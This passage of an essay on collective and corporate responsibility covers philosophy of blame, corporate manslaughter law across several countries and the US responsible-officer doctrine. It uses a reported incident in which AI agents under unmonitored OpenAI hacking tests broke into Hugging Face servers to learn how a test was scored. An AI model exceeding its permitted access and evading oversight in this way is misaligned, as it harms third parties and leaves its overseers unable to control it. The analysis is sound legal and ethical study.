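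Braham and van Hees concede that Pettit is right if tactical voting is unacceptable, and that it may be wrong to expect tactical voting from experts whose job is to judge the facts. Safety reviewers are such experts. If they gave false answers to get the result they wanted, the company would no longer know what its tests had covered, so Pettit has the stronger argument here.

But Boris had honest alternatives, such as objecting in writing, asking for a direct vote or telling a manager that most of the committee opposed the release. Pettit assumes that the workers may not have been able to see where their procedure would lead. That excuse may work for the first vote, but it weakens when the same reviewers use the rule every month. The philosopher Frank Hindriks also objects to Pettit that people can be accountable for their mistaken beliefs. An expert whose careless answer settled one of the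 questions is at fault for that answer, whatever they thought of the final decision.

Some responsibility voids remain despite these replies. Two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, and each must guess between two equally likely places. If they guess differently, neither is responsible for the missed meeting, because neither had a better choice. The same can happen in a committee, even if tactical voting is allowed. Suppose three engineers hold two separate majority votes, one on whether a model should write its logs in a new format and one on whether the monitor should read that format. If the results don't match, the monitor can't read the logs. One engineer's vote on the logs matters only if the other two split. Even then, the safe choice depends on the result of the monitor vote, which the engineer can't predict, so no vote is safer than any other. The engineers could avoid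 the problem by talking first, so if they had the chance and didn't take it, they may be at fault for that.

In *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), Braham and van Hees proved that these problems are hard to eliminate by design. They call responsibility fragmented when the people responsible for an outcome are responsible for different features of it. For example, a hiring committee's votes are tied between three candidates: a man and a woman who both study voting theory, and a male econometrician. The chair breaks the tie in favour of the man who studies voting theory. Those who voted for the woman helped to get a voting theorist appointed, but not a man, while those who voted for the econometrician helped to get a man appointed, but not a voting theorist. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the outcome.

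Braham and van Hees proved that a procedure can rule out both voids and fragmentation only if one person can force any outcome, whatever the others do. Under any other procedure, some possible combination of choices will produce one of these defects, though not every group decision will have one. They recommend accepting fragmentation, because voids would let culpable managers escape responsibility. An AI company that follows this advice should expect an investigation to find several people responsible for different parts of an accident, with no one responsible for all of it.

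### Wrong together, blameless apart

Individualists hold that blame always belongs to individual people, even when it is hard to trace. Porter and colleagues take a mild version of this position. They treat institutions as moral agents but assume, as a simplification, that an institution's moral agency reduces to that of its members. The philosopher Derek Parfit went further in *What We Together Do* (1988), an unpublished draft he described as very rough. He argued that groups don't make decisions over and above those of their members, and wrote, "Blame attaches only to individuals."

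Yet Parfit also thought that a group could act wrongly when each of its members acted rightly. Suppose two teams can each use an old tool or a new one. The best result comes if both use the new tool, the next best if both use the old one, and the result is bad if they use different tools. If both teams use the old tool, each has done the best it could given the other's choice. Together they could have done better, so in one sense they acted wrongly as a group.

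An act can be wrong in a sense that carries no blame. Parfit separated what would be right if we knew all the facts from what is right given the evidence, and tied blame to the evidence. Suppose ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts and a rescuer doesn't know which. The rescuer should close the floodgate that is sure to save nine, rather than one that would save either all ten or none. With full knowledge, the rescuer would have chosen differently, but they aren't to blame. On this view, "the company did wrong" can mean only that its staff could together have done better. Pettit's best reply is that people mean more than this when they demand an apology, compensation or reform from a company, and that an organisation can respond to such demands as a body.

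### Taking part in a harm

A different problem arises when people take part in a harm but make no difference to it. Two men shoot a victim at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed. Each can say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit's best-known example, which the New Statesman retells, has a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that raises every victim's pain too slightly for the victim to notice, but together the torturers cause agony.

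In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit held that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) discusses this claim and the dispute it started. Parfit withdrew the claim in a 1988 draft, writing that "the mistake was mine", and explained the wrongs without appealing to the group. When two gunmen shoot the same person without knowing about each other, each is trying to kill, which is enough to condemn him. When many torturers each inflict a tiny amount of pain on a thousand people, each causes as much pain in total as if he had fully tortured one person. This second explanation requires that pain can get worse without the victim noticing.

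Parfit's change of mind makes it harder to excuse individuals. Someone who expects their warning to be ignored may say that speaking up would achieve nothing. Parfit answers that they ought to give the warning if it can't make things worse and there is any chance that enough others will join in. This argument loses its force only if they could be sure of failure or if speaking up had a real downside. His moral demand is stricter than the law, which might excuse the silent tester.

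Kutz kept an idea that Parfit gave up, arguing in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, even if their own part made no difference. His main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved so many aircraft that any one crew could say the city would have burned without them. Kutz replied that each airman is connected to the victims because he meant to do his part in the raid.

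One could object that this principle spreads blame too widely, since a payroll clerk also means to do their part in the company's work. Kutz replies that the form of accountability depends on a person's role and relation to the victims. One participant may deserve punishment, while another owes only an acknowledgement or help repairing the harm.

Kutz's argument is strongest when the group intends the harm, and nobody at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face. It can still apply when people knowingly take a risk together. An employee who helped run hacking tests, knowing that nobody was monitoring the agents, shared in taking that risk even if the tests would have gone ahead without them. But the argument doesn't cover someone who had written a faulty training task weeks earlier without knowing how the model would be tested.

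## Can the law add small faults together?

Whoever wrote a faulty training task at OpenAI may deserve no blame, and the same may be true of most people whose decisions led to the attack on Hugging Face. Courts faced this problem long before AI companies existed, in cases about shipping, railways and hospitals. English judges at first refused to convict a company of manslaughter unless they could identify one guilty senior person. Several countries now let a court find fault in the organisation itself, but they use quite different tests.

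### A ferry with its doors open

On 6 March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open. Water poured onto the car deck and the ship capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The assistant bosun, whose job was to shut the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer should have made sure they were shut but left the car deck too early. The captain, David Lewry, could not see the doors from the bridge and assumed all was well because no one had reported a problem. Captains in the fleet had asked for a warning light, and managers ashore had dismissed the idea.

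The Independent's *When tragedy strikes, who is to blame?* recalls that a public inquiry blamed members of the crew but also described the company as "infected with the disease of sloppiness". Prosecutors charged the owner, P&O European Ferries, and seven people with manslaughter. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*, the trial ended after 27 days. The judge, Michael Turner, ruled that there was not enough evidence to convict the company or five of the seven, and prosecutors dropped the case against the other two. The charges depended on the danger having been obvious, and Turner's difficulty was that none of the defendants had found it obvious "until it happened to them". Lewry's lawyer pointed out that the same procedures had worked on 60,000 crossings.

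The company was acquitted because its senior managers were acquitted. Turner accepted that a company could in principle commit manslaughter, which some lawyers had doubted. But he would not combine the lapses of several managers into one serious failure.

### Whose mind is the company's?

The prosecution failed because of the identification doctrine. A company has no mind of its own, so English judges looked for a person senior enough to count as the company and asked whether that person was guilty. In the leading case, *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1972), a Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the reduced packets and put out full-price ones, and the shop's manager failed to notice. Tesco argued that it had taken proper precautions and that the mistake was another person's. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, agreed, because the manager of one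 shop among hundreds was not the company. Lord Reid explained that when somebody senior enough acts as the company, "his mind which directs his acts is the mind of the company".

The doctrine protects a careful company from a conviction for one shop worker's mistake. It also favours large companies. Parsons (2026) points out in *Senior managers beware…* that manslaughter prosecutions could succeed only against small companies. The managing director of a small firm may both write the safety rules and ignore them. In a large firm, several layers of staff separate the board from the lapse that kills someone.

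The Southall rail crash tested the doctrine again. In September 1997 an express train hit a freight train in west London, killing seven people and injuring 151. The express had two safety systems designed to stop a train from passing a red signal, and both were switched off. The driver, alone in the cab, missed two warning signals and saw the red one too late to stop. Prosecutors charged the train company with manslaughter, but the trial judge ruled that the charge required an individual whose guilt could count as the company's. The company then pleaded guilty to a safety offence and paid a £1.5 million fine for what the judge called "a serious fault of senior management". Prosecutors charged no employee except the driver.

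The Attorney General, the government's chief lawyer, asked the Court of Appeal to clarify the law. His counsel argued that the company had broken its own duty to run trains safely, so the prosecution did not need to find a guilty manager. He also argued that a series of minor management failures could add up to gross negligence. In *Attorney General's Reference No 2 of 1999* (2000), the court rejected both arguments. On the second it wrote: "We reject the suggestion that aggregation has any proper role to play." The court left any change to Parliament.

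The judges relied partly on an earlier ruling that evidence against one defendant cannot strengthen the case against another. That rule is fair to individuals, who should not go to prison for their colleagues' combined mistakes, but it is less convincing when the defendant is the company that employed them all. Aggregation is also difficult in practice, because investigators would still have to establish what each senior manager did and knew. If one manager believed the safety system was on and another knew it was off, it is hard to say what they add up to.

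The train company could be guilty of the safety offence because health and safety law places a duty directly on the employer, who must do what is reasonably practicable to keep people safe. In an earlier case, a worker at British Steel had died when a platform collapsed, and the company argued that its senior management had taken reasonable care. The appeal judges upheld the company's conviction, saying that such a defence would "drive a juggernaut through the legislative scheme". After Southall, English courts could convict a large company of exposing its passengers to danger, but in practice they could not convict it of manslaughter when passengers died.

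### Judging how the company was run

Seven years later, Parliament passed the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*. Under the Act, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care. A breach is gross if the conduct "falls far below what can reasonably be expected of the organisation". The way senior management runs those activities must also be "a substantial element in the breach". Senior managers are people with significant roles in running all or a substantial part of the organisation.

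Jurors therefore no longer need to find one manager guilty of manslaughter. They judge the organisation's arrangements, though a failure only by junior staff is still not enough to convict it. The only punishments are a fine and orders to fix the problem or publicise the conviction. Section 18 of the Act bars prosecutors from charging individuals even with helping the organisation to commit the offence. They can still charge a person with ordinary manslaughter, which requires proof of that person's own gross negligence.

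Prosecutors sometimes bring both kinds of charge. After a worker fell to his death through a factory roof in 2008, they charged the company, Lion Steel, and three of its directors. In his sentencing remarks, *R v Lion Steel*, the judge, Gilbart, explains that some evidence about the directors' earlier conduct was admissible against them but not against the company on the new charge of corporate manslaughter. He refused to try those charges together because the jury instructions would have been of "baffling complexity". The company eventually pleaded guilty to corporate manslaughter, and all three directors went free.

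Proving a gross breach is hard in any case. In *R v. Cornish and Maidstone Tunbridge Wells* (2016), an anaesthetist and the hospital trust that employed him went on trial after a patient died following an emergency caesarean. The judge described the test for the doctor's manslaughter charge as "a very high hurdle for the Crown to meet". He stopped the trial, and both defendants were cleared.

Australia went further by writing aggregation into its federal Criminal Code. Under section 12.4, which covers offences that require negligence, a company may be negligent even if no individual employee was. Its conduct must be "negligent when viewed as a whole", which means "aggregating the conduct of any number of its employees, agents or officers". The Attorney-General's Department's *12.4 Negligence*, part of an official guide to the Code, adds that the combined conduct must fall far short of reasonable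 care and the risk must have been high. The standard is that of a reasonable company, so one employee's limited abilities don't excuse the employer.

Under section 12.4 of the Code, a court may also infer a company's negligence from its failure to provide "adequate systems for conveying relevant information to relevant persons". What OpenAI's responders learned in June about the agents' message board either did not reach the leaders of the July response or did not register with them. If a federal offence of negligence covered the harm, an Australian prosecutor could present that gap as the company's own fault.

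For crimes that require intention, knowledge or recklessness, the Code lets prosecutors rely on corporate culture instead. They can show that the company had a culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance", or that it failed to create one that required compliance. Culture includes unwritten practices as well as policies, so a written rule does not protect a company whose staff reasonably believe that managers want them to ignore it.

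The law professor Eric Colvin argues that a company's culture can supply the guilty intention even if no individual had it. The Attorney-General's Department's *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence* disagrees and gives the example of a building firm with a poor safety culture, where a crane driver breaks the rules and kills a colleague. The firm could be guilty of manslaughter by negligence, but not of murder unless somebody had a murderer's state of mind, because otherwise nothing would separate a murderous company from a careless one. The government's objection seems right, because a bad culture can explain why somebody decided to break the law but can't replace that decision. The complexity of these rules was one reason why the government asked the Australian Law Reform Commission (2020) to review them.

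Canada's version falls between the British and Australian ones. Section 22.1 of the *Criminal Code* lets prosecutors combine the conduct of two or more representatives, who can be employees or contractors. Prosecutors must show that the conduct would have been criminal "if it had been the conduct of only one representative", and that the responsible senior officer, or the senior officers together, departed "markedly" from the care that could reasonably be expected to prevent the offence.

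The Department of Justice Canada's *A Plain Language Guide* gives the example of a factory with three safety systems. If one worker turns off all three and people die, that worker would probably face prosecution. If instead three workers each turn off one, believing the other two are still running, none of them has shown reckless disregard for life. None is likely to face prosecution, even though all three systems are off. The court would then ask whether management should have had a system to stop workers from doing this independently. Senior officers need not rank near the top of the company. Lavery, a Canadian law firm, describes a case in which a court convicted the company CFG because of its head mechanic's role.

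### Knowledge held in pieces

American federal law never adopted the narrow English rule. It generally holds a company guilty of a crime that any employee, however junior, commits at work at least partly for the company's benefit. The American rule is harder to apply when a crime requires knowledge and no single employee knew enough.

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit let jurors add together what a bank's employees each knew. Banks had to report any cash withdrawal above $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer named James McDonough handed a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank filed no reports. The trial judge told jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rules, another a second part and another a third, "the bank knows them all". The First Circuit called this instruction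 "not only proper but necessary" for a company that divides its work into compartments.

The jury convicted the bank on all 31 remaining counts but acquitted the two head tellers who were tried as individuals. The bank's combined knowledge did not count as either teller's own. Nor was that knowledge enough by itself to convict the bank, because the offence also had to be wilful. Wilfulness required either an employee who deliberately broke the rules or "flagrant organizational indifference" by the bank.

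In a 1997 article, the lawyers Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued that the older cases the court cited for the doctrine did not really add together innocent pieces of knowledge. The facts of the bank's own case support their doubts about how much aggregation mattered, since a former teller testified that one head teller knew a withdrawal was reportable and chose not to report it because McDonough was "a good customer". In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the government use collective knowledge to prove that a contractor had knowingly submitted false claims. The court objected to constructing guilty knowledge from innocent pieces of knowledge held by people who might never have been in contact.

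That objection is strongest when nobody could have been expected to connect what different employees knew. It is weaker in OpenAI's case, because by 5 July 2026 some of its staff knew about the message board and others knew that an intruder had taken control of the same server. Under the approach in the Bank of New England case, OpenAI knew both facts. A prosecutor would still have to find an offence for which that knowledge mattered.

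### Duties the organisation owes directly

Victims who want compensation face a different obstacle, because ordinary vicarious liability requires a careless employee, and many American hospitals could reply that the careless doctor was an independent contractor. Illinois's highest court weakened that defence in *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965). An 18-year-old broke his leg playing college football, and a doctor put it in a plaster cast. Over the following days his toes became swollen, dark and cold, and he eventually lost the lower leg. The court held that the jury could find the hospital itself negligent for having too few nurses trained to recognise the danger and for not requiring a second opinion.

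In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's highest court used this idea to set out four duties. A hospital must keep its buildings and equipment safe, choose competent doctors, oversee everyone who treats patients there, and adopt and enforce adequate rules. A patient can sue for a breach of these duties without proving that a particular doctor was negligent, but must show that the hospital knew or should have known of the problem. A lower Pennsylvania court added in 1995 that the doctrine concerns systemic failings. A hospital is not liable under it just because a nurse leaves one catheter in too long, but may be liable if it should have noticed a pattern of infections and wrote no rule in response.

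German civil law reached a similar result in a different way. The Civil Code lets employers escape liability for a worker's wrong if they prove that they chose and supervised the worker carefully. A large company could easily use that defence by showing that it had picked a good middle manager. The courts responded by holding that the company itself has a duty to organise its work properly. Lawyers call a breach of this duty organisational fault (*Organisationsverschulden*).

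The courts later eased the victim's burden of proof too. In 1968 Germany's highest civil court decided a claim by a poultry farmer whose hens had died after a vet gave them a contaminated vaccine. The farmer could not find out who in the laboratory had made the mistake, so the court required the manufacturer to prove it was not at fault. Outsiders harmed by an AI model are in much the same position as that farmer, because the lab holds the records.

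### Back to the senior manager

Britain's newest reform again makes an organisation's guilt depend on an individual's. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 came into force on 29 June. As Wallace's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains, if a senior manager commits any offence while acting within their actual or apparent authority, the organisation commits it too. An earlier law had applied this rule only to economic crimes. Whether someone counts as a senior manager depends on their real influence, whatever their job title. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability to all offences* (2026) notes that good compliance procedures are no defence for a company.

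This replaces the handful of people who counted as the company in 1972 with a much larger group, but it does not add their faults together. One senior manager must still have committed the whole offence. Chambers' *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* expects the section to cover gross negligence manslaughter by a manager in charge of safety. A court may have to decide this, because the 2007 Act abolished that form of manslaughter for companies. Either way, prosecutors now have more reason to look for a guilty manager, because finding one lets them convict the company too.

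Failure-to-prevent offences focus mainly on the company's precautions. Britain created them for bribery in 2010, for helping others to evade tax in 2017 and for fraud in 2023. In the fraud version, prosecutors must prove that somebody associated with a large organisation committed fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation is then guilty unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Prosecutors don't have to show that a manager knew. But somebody must have committed the fraud, so a collection of small lapses doesn't trigger the offence.

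### Five lapses and one death

Suppose an AI company sells hospitals a system that controls drug pumps. A tester skips the rarest drugs because a colleague's tests usually cover them. An engineer forgets to switch a dose limit back on after a repair. A reviewer approves the next update after reading only the summary. A worker monitoring the system closes an alert that looks like forty earlier false alarms, and someone in customer support leaves a hospital's complaint until Monday. On Sunday the system gives a patient ten times the right dose, and the patient dies. Any one of the five could have prevented the death, but none was grossly negligent.

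The table assumes that each country has an offence or claim that fits the facts, and that Pennsylvania's courts would extend their hospital rule to this company.

| Rule | What the court must find | Is the company liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Identification doctrine | One person who counts as the company was grossly negligent | No |
| UK 2007 Act | A gross breach, in which senior management's arrangements were a substantial element | Only if, for example, managers had let every check rely on the others |
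| Australia, section 12.4 | Everyone's conduct together fell far short of reasonable care | Quite possibly |
| Canada, section 22.1 | The five lapses would be criminal if one person had committed them all, and senior officers departed markedly from proper care | Possibly, depending on the senior officers |
| American collective knowledge | The employees between them knew the relevant facts | Only for a crime of knowledge, usually with proof of wilfulness too |
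| Pennsylvania hospital rule | The organisation's rules or supervision were inadequate, and it should have known | It pays if such lapses were routine |
| German organisational fault | The company cannot show that it organised its work properly | It probably pays |
| UK 2026 Act | A senior manager committed the offence | No |

None of these rules allows a court to convict any of the five employees. The tester's lapse becomes part of the case against the company, but that doesn't make it more serious for the tester. Canada's rule comes closest to finding an individual at fault, because the court may have to decide that one senior officer fell markedly short of the expected standard. Even then, the court convicts the organisation, not the officer, and it can reach the same result by judging the senior officers collectively.

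Ordinary negligence law allows a finding against an individual here. If the engineer was careless in leaving the dose limit off, the patient's family can sue the engineer, and the company must pay as the employer. But that finding rests entirely on the engineer's own lapse, and the four colleagues' lapses do not make it easier to prove.

The best criminal rule depends partly on what the conviction is for. The 2007 Act suits the aim of condemning bad management, since five unlucky lapses in a well-run company would not be enough to convict. Section 12.4 is better for convicting companies so fragmented that nobody managed the risk at all. Its supporters also see it as a protection for employees. The official Australian guide quotes the criminal lawyer Brent Fisse, who thought that when fault runs through an organisation, it is better to hold the company liable than to "prosecute a few scapegoats".

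### When a machine does the act

All these rules concern what people did, knew or failed to do. In the attack on Hugging Face, AI agents broke into the servers, and a model cannot be guilty of a crime. Neither American nor British law gives a prosecutor an easy way to treat a model's acts as the company's, because both start from a person with a guilty mind.

Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, would remove that obstacle by treating the AI much like an employee. If a company controls a system and benefits from what it does, the system's conduct would count as the company's. Courts would infer the required state of mind from patterns of harmful behaviour. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, calls this an elegant repair but objects that the company's guilt would not depend on how good its safeguards were, that patterns of behaviour may be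 hard and expensive to prove, and that prosecutors would have to fit a machine's conduct to the elements of crimes written for people.

The July attack shows a further difficulty with Diamantis's rule. If the agents' purposes counted as the company's, OpenAI would have broken into another business mainly to find out how its own test was scored. It is also doubtful that OpenAI controlled the agents by then or gained anything from what they did. The rule seems better suited to a trading program that manipulates a market for its owner's profit.

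Mukherjee and Chang's *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes using the machine's behaviour only as evidence about the people behind it. A court would treat the goals the system pursued, what it could predict and its safety features as signs of human intent, foresight and care. It would then map how developers, the companies that adapt or run the system, and users each contributed to the harm. Safety features are the most useful of the three kinds of evidence because somebody chose them, whereas a misaligned model's goals are poor evidence of what anyone at the company wanted.

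Slabe's own proposal adapts the failure-to-prevent offences. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold, and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. Internal use would count as deployment, so the offence would cover a test run like OpenAI's. The company would then be guilty unless it proved it had taken reasonable precautions to prevent such harm. Slabe describes this as "a negligence offence with the onus of persuasion reversed". He puts the burden on the company because it holds the evidence, and rejects strict criminal liability because careful labs would be convicted along with careless ones.

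This is the more promising of the two ideas for a case like Hugging Face, since a jury would examine the unmonitored tests and the restart directly and could ignore what the agents were thinking. But the details leave gaps. If one company develops a model and another deploys it, neither has done both. The threshold might also exclude break-ins that cause little measurable damage, perhaps including the July attack. And "reasonable precautions" is a vague standard for work that few companies do, so early juries would have to define it as they decided cases, after the harm had happened.

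An offence designed to judge the organisation could also give it a strong reason to blame an employee. Slabe wants "a trial of the safeguards, with evidence, in public". A company defending itself in such a trial would want to show that its procedures were sound and that somebody failed to follow them, much as Tesco blamed its shop manager.

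## When is an officer punished for what subordinates did?

Under the responsible-officer rule, an American court can convict a manager of a violation that subordinates committed if the manager had the power to prevent it, even if the manager didn't take part or know about it. Lawyers often call this the Park doctrine, after one of the two Supreme Court cases behind it. It covers only a few kinds of offence, mainly involving food, medicines and pollution, and judges still disagree about whether it is a form of negligence or something harsher.

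### Pills from Buffalo and rats in Baltimore

Joseph Dotterweich ran Buffalo Pharmacal, a company that bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them to customers. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 makes it a crime to ship a drug across state lines if it is adulterated, for example because its strength is wrong, or misbranded, with a false or inadequate label. The products included a heart medicine, according to the Food and Drug Administration's notice of the case, *Adulteration and misbranding of digitalis tablets*. A jury convicted Dotterweich on three counts but could not agree about the company. An appeals court overturned his conviction, reasoning that only the company had broken the law.

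In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court restored the conviction by five votes to four, although nobody had shown that Dotterweich knew about the faulty drugs. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that a corporation can act only through people, and that everyone with "a responsible share" in the forbidden shipment commits the offence. Congress had put the risk on people who could at least find out what they were selling, because their customers could not protect themselves. Frankfurter thought it "too treacherous" to define which employees have a responsible share, and trusted prosecutors, judges and juries to decide. Justice Frank Murphy objected that guilt is personal and that, without a plain instruction from Congress, a court should not convict someone who had no bad intention and took no part.

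John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 12 general warehouses. In April 1970 the FDA wrote to him about signs of rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors spent 12 days in the Baltimore warehouse, where they found rat and mouse droppings and a bale of lime Jello with a hole chewed in it. When they came back in March 1972, conditions were better but rodents were still getting at the food.

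Acme pleaded guilty, but Park went to trial and testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates". He said that after the FDA wrote to him about Baltimore, he learned that the vice-president in charge there was dealing with it, and he did not believe he could have done anything more constructive. The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts. An appeals court overturned the verdict because the jury could convict him without finding any "wrongful action" by Park himself.

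The Supreme Court reinstated Park's conviction by six votes to three in *United States v. Park* (1975). Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that prosecutors make out their case by showing that the officer's position gave him "responsibility and authority" to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. Officers must look for violations and correct them, but their main duty is to set up measures that prevent them.

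Burger allowed one defence, for an officer who was "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation, since the Act does not demand the impossible. The officer has to produce some evidence of powerlessness, and the prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the officer had that power. Park never asked the judge to instruct the jury on this defence. Burger hinted that it would not have helped him much, because a president might be able to keep rats out of the warehouses even if he could not watch over 874 shops.

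### What prosecutors can leave out

Someone at the Baltimore warehouse left gaps under the doors, and others presumably walked past the rodent droppings. The prosecutors did not have to identify these people or determine how much each lapse had contributed. They started from the violation and charged a person who could have stopped it. Burger held that the officer's failure to use his authority was "a sufficient causal link".

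This avoids much of the problem of many hands, but prosecutors still have to choose whom to charge, because several people may have had the power to prevent the violation. The vice-president in charge of Baltimore was much closer to the rat problem than Park was, but prosecutors charged only Park and the company, and called the vice-president as a witness.

The rule would also change the result in the drug-pump example, where five employees of an AI company each made a small mistake and a patient died. American law treats software that controls a drug pump as a medical device, and a device counts as adulterated if its maker did not follow the required quality procedures. If the five mistakes amounted to a failure to follow those procedures, prosecutors could charge the chief executive with a misdemeanor, which carries at most one year in prison. They would not have to show that any of the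 five was grossly negligent or that the chief executive knew of the problem. The conviction would be for selling an adulterated device rather than for causing the death.

### Does the officer have to be careless?

Justice Potter Stewart dissented in Park's case, but he agreed with much of Burger's opinion, which he called "the language of negligence". He objected to the trial judge's instructions, which in his view told jurors little more than to convict Park if they held him accountable. Stewart read the opinion to mean that a senior position creates a duty of care and that an officer is guilty only if they breach it. On a stricter reading, an officer is guilty if a violation occurred and they had the power to prevent it.

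The question matters more when an officer faces prison. As early as 1943, an appeals court upheld a three-month sentence for the president of a company that shipped adulterated eggs. Another egg case raised the question directly seventy years later.

Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa business with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. Tests of the hens and barns had found salmonella increasingly often since 2006, but the company tested the eggs themselves only once before July 2010. That year about 56,000 Americans fell ill after eating contaminated eggs. Inspectors found live and dead rodents in the buildings and manure piled to the rafters. The company admitted bribing an official to release eggs that had failed a quality check. Both DeCosters pleaded guilty as responsible officers but stated that they had not known the eggs were contaminated.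 The judge fined each of them $100,000 and sentenced each to three months in prison.

The three judges who heard the appeal in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016) each wrote an opinion. Judge Diana Murphy upheld the sentences, finding that the DeCosters had been negligent. She held that the rule differs from vicarious liability because it punishes officers for their own failure to prevent the violation. She also thought three months in prison short enough to be constitutional for an offence that requires no guilty knowledge. Judge Raymond Gruender agreed with the result but went further, writing that a court may convict an officer for a subordinate's violation only if the officer was negligent. Judge Arlen Beam dissented. The government had accepted that nobody at the company knew the eggs were contaminated, and until July 2010 no regulation had required the company to test them. Beam concluded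 that prison for such "almost wholly nonculpable conduct" was unconstitutional.

Two judges found the DeCosters negligent, but only one said the rule requires negligence. Park's own case gives Gruender's reading some support. The Supreme Court let the jury hear about the 1970 letter because the letter undermined Park's claim that he had been justified in relying on his subordinates. If power alone made him guilty, it is hard to see why justified reliance would have mattered. But Burger refused to require proof of "wrongful action". The Supreme Court could have settled the matter but declined to hear the DeCosters' case in 2017 (Liskow, *U.S. Supreme Court's Decision Not to Take Certiorari*).

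The negligence reading would make less difference to most defendants than it might seem, because Burger required "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance". An officer can fall short of it while doing what many ordinary managers would do.

### OxyContin and bone cement

The Purdue case is the clearest modern example of officers convicted for their position alone. Employees at the Purdue Frederick Company had marketed OxyContin, with intent to mislead, as less addictive than other painkillers. In 2007 the company pleaded guilty to a felony and accepted penalties of about $600 million. Three senior executives, Michael Friedman, Paul Goldenheim and Howard Udell, pleaded guilty to misdemeanor misbranding. They admitted only that they had the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the false claims. The judge fined each of them $5,000 and ordered three years' probation and 400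 hours of community service. The three also had to give up about $34.5 million of their pay in total.

A few months later the US health department barred the executives from federal health programmes for 20 years. Medicare and the other programmes would not pay for anything the executives supplied, which in effect shut them out of companies that sell to the government. Officials later cut the period to 15 years and then to 12. The law on exclusion required a misdemeanor "relating to fraud", and the executives argued that a misdemeanor requiring no guilty mind could not meet that requirement.

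In *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the Department of Health and Human Services could bar three former Purdue Pharma executives from federal health programs, because the facts behind their misdemeanor convictions included a fraud, even though other people had committed it. But the court found that the department had not justified a 12-year ban. The normal period was three years, and the precedents the department cited all involved felonies or people imprisoned for defrauding Medicare. The court sent the case back for the department to reconsider.

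Four executives of the medical device maker Synthes received prison sentences in 2011, but they had done much more than hold senior jobs. Synthes and its subsidiary Norian sold a bone cement whose label warned against using it for certain spinal fractures. According to the Justice Department's *Former Executives of International Medical Device Maker Sentenced to Prison* (2011), the company's own studies had shown that the cement made blood clot in a test tube, and that in a pig the clots lodged in the lungs. The company still had surgeons try the cement on spinal fractures without the FDA's permission. It stopped only after a third patient died on the operating table, and then misled the FDA's inspectors.

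The Synthes executives pleaded guilty to the same kind of misdemeanor as the men from Purdue. Two went to prison for nine months, one for eight and one for five. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge reaffirms 9 month sentence of Synthes executive* (2011), the judge wrote that one of them had "personally participated in an elaborate, carefully implemented scheme". Prosecutors could use the misdemeanor because it was easier to prove, but the judge considered the executives' own conduct when setting the sentences.

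### How often prosecutors use the rule

Prosecutors used the rule extensively in the 1960s and 1970s, according to the FDA Law Blog's *Will We See More Strict Liability Prosecutions?* (2009). Prosecutors now rarely use it. In *Holding Pharmaceutical and Medical Device Executives Accountable as Responsible Corporate Officers* (2022), Daval, Avorn and Kesselheim searched court records, Justice Department announcements and legal journals for cases against drug and device executives since 2000. They found 13 prosecutions of executives from six companies. Eleven defendants pleaded guilty and juries convicted the other two.

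In ten of the 13 cases, prosecutors also alleged that the executive had been personally involved or complicit. The other three cases were against the Purdue executives. Of the 16 largest drug-industry settlements between 2000 and 2015 that involved violations of the food and drug law, only Purdue's led to charges under the rule. The search left out food companies, so it does not include the DeCosters. It could also have missed cases where an executive threatened with a charge pleaded to something else. Even so, it suggests that American prosecutors almost never convict drug or device executives solely because of their position.

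In 2010 the FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, promised to hold more corporate officials responsible, and the next year the agency published criteria for choosing cases. Its guidelines treat an officer's knowledge of the violation as a factor to weigh but do not require it. But the law firm Skadden (2018) reviewed the previous ten years and found that the government had mainly pursued officers who allegedly knew of the violations, some of whom had first faced felony charges.

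Recent cases fit the same pattern. Three former executives of Magellan Diagnostics, whose lead-testing devices gave falsely low results, pleaded guilty in 2025. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Enforcement Review* (2026) notes that the chief executive and the chief operating officer both admitted intent to defraud and mislead. Their convictions therefore did not depend on their positions, though Daoust and Johnson, in *United States v. Winslow*, present the case as a sign that the government still relies on the Park doctrine.

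The longest recent sentences came under a different law, which covers consumer safety. In June 2025 a judge sent two executives to prison for 38 and 40 months for conspiracy and for not reporting that their companies' dehumidifiers were defective. Cooley's *First Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025) explains that no executive had been convicted under that law before. Both men appealed. Failure to report is a crime under that law only if the violation is knowing and wilful, so the prosecution had to prove what each man knew.

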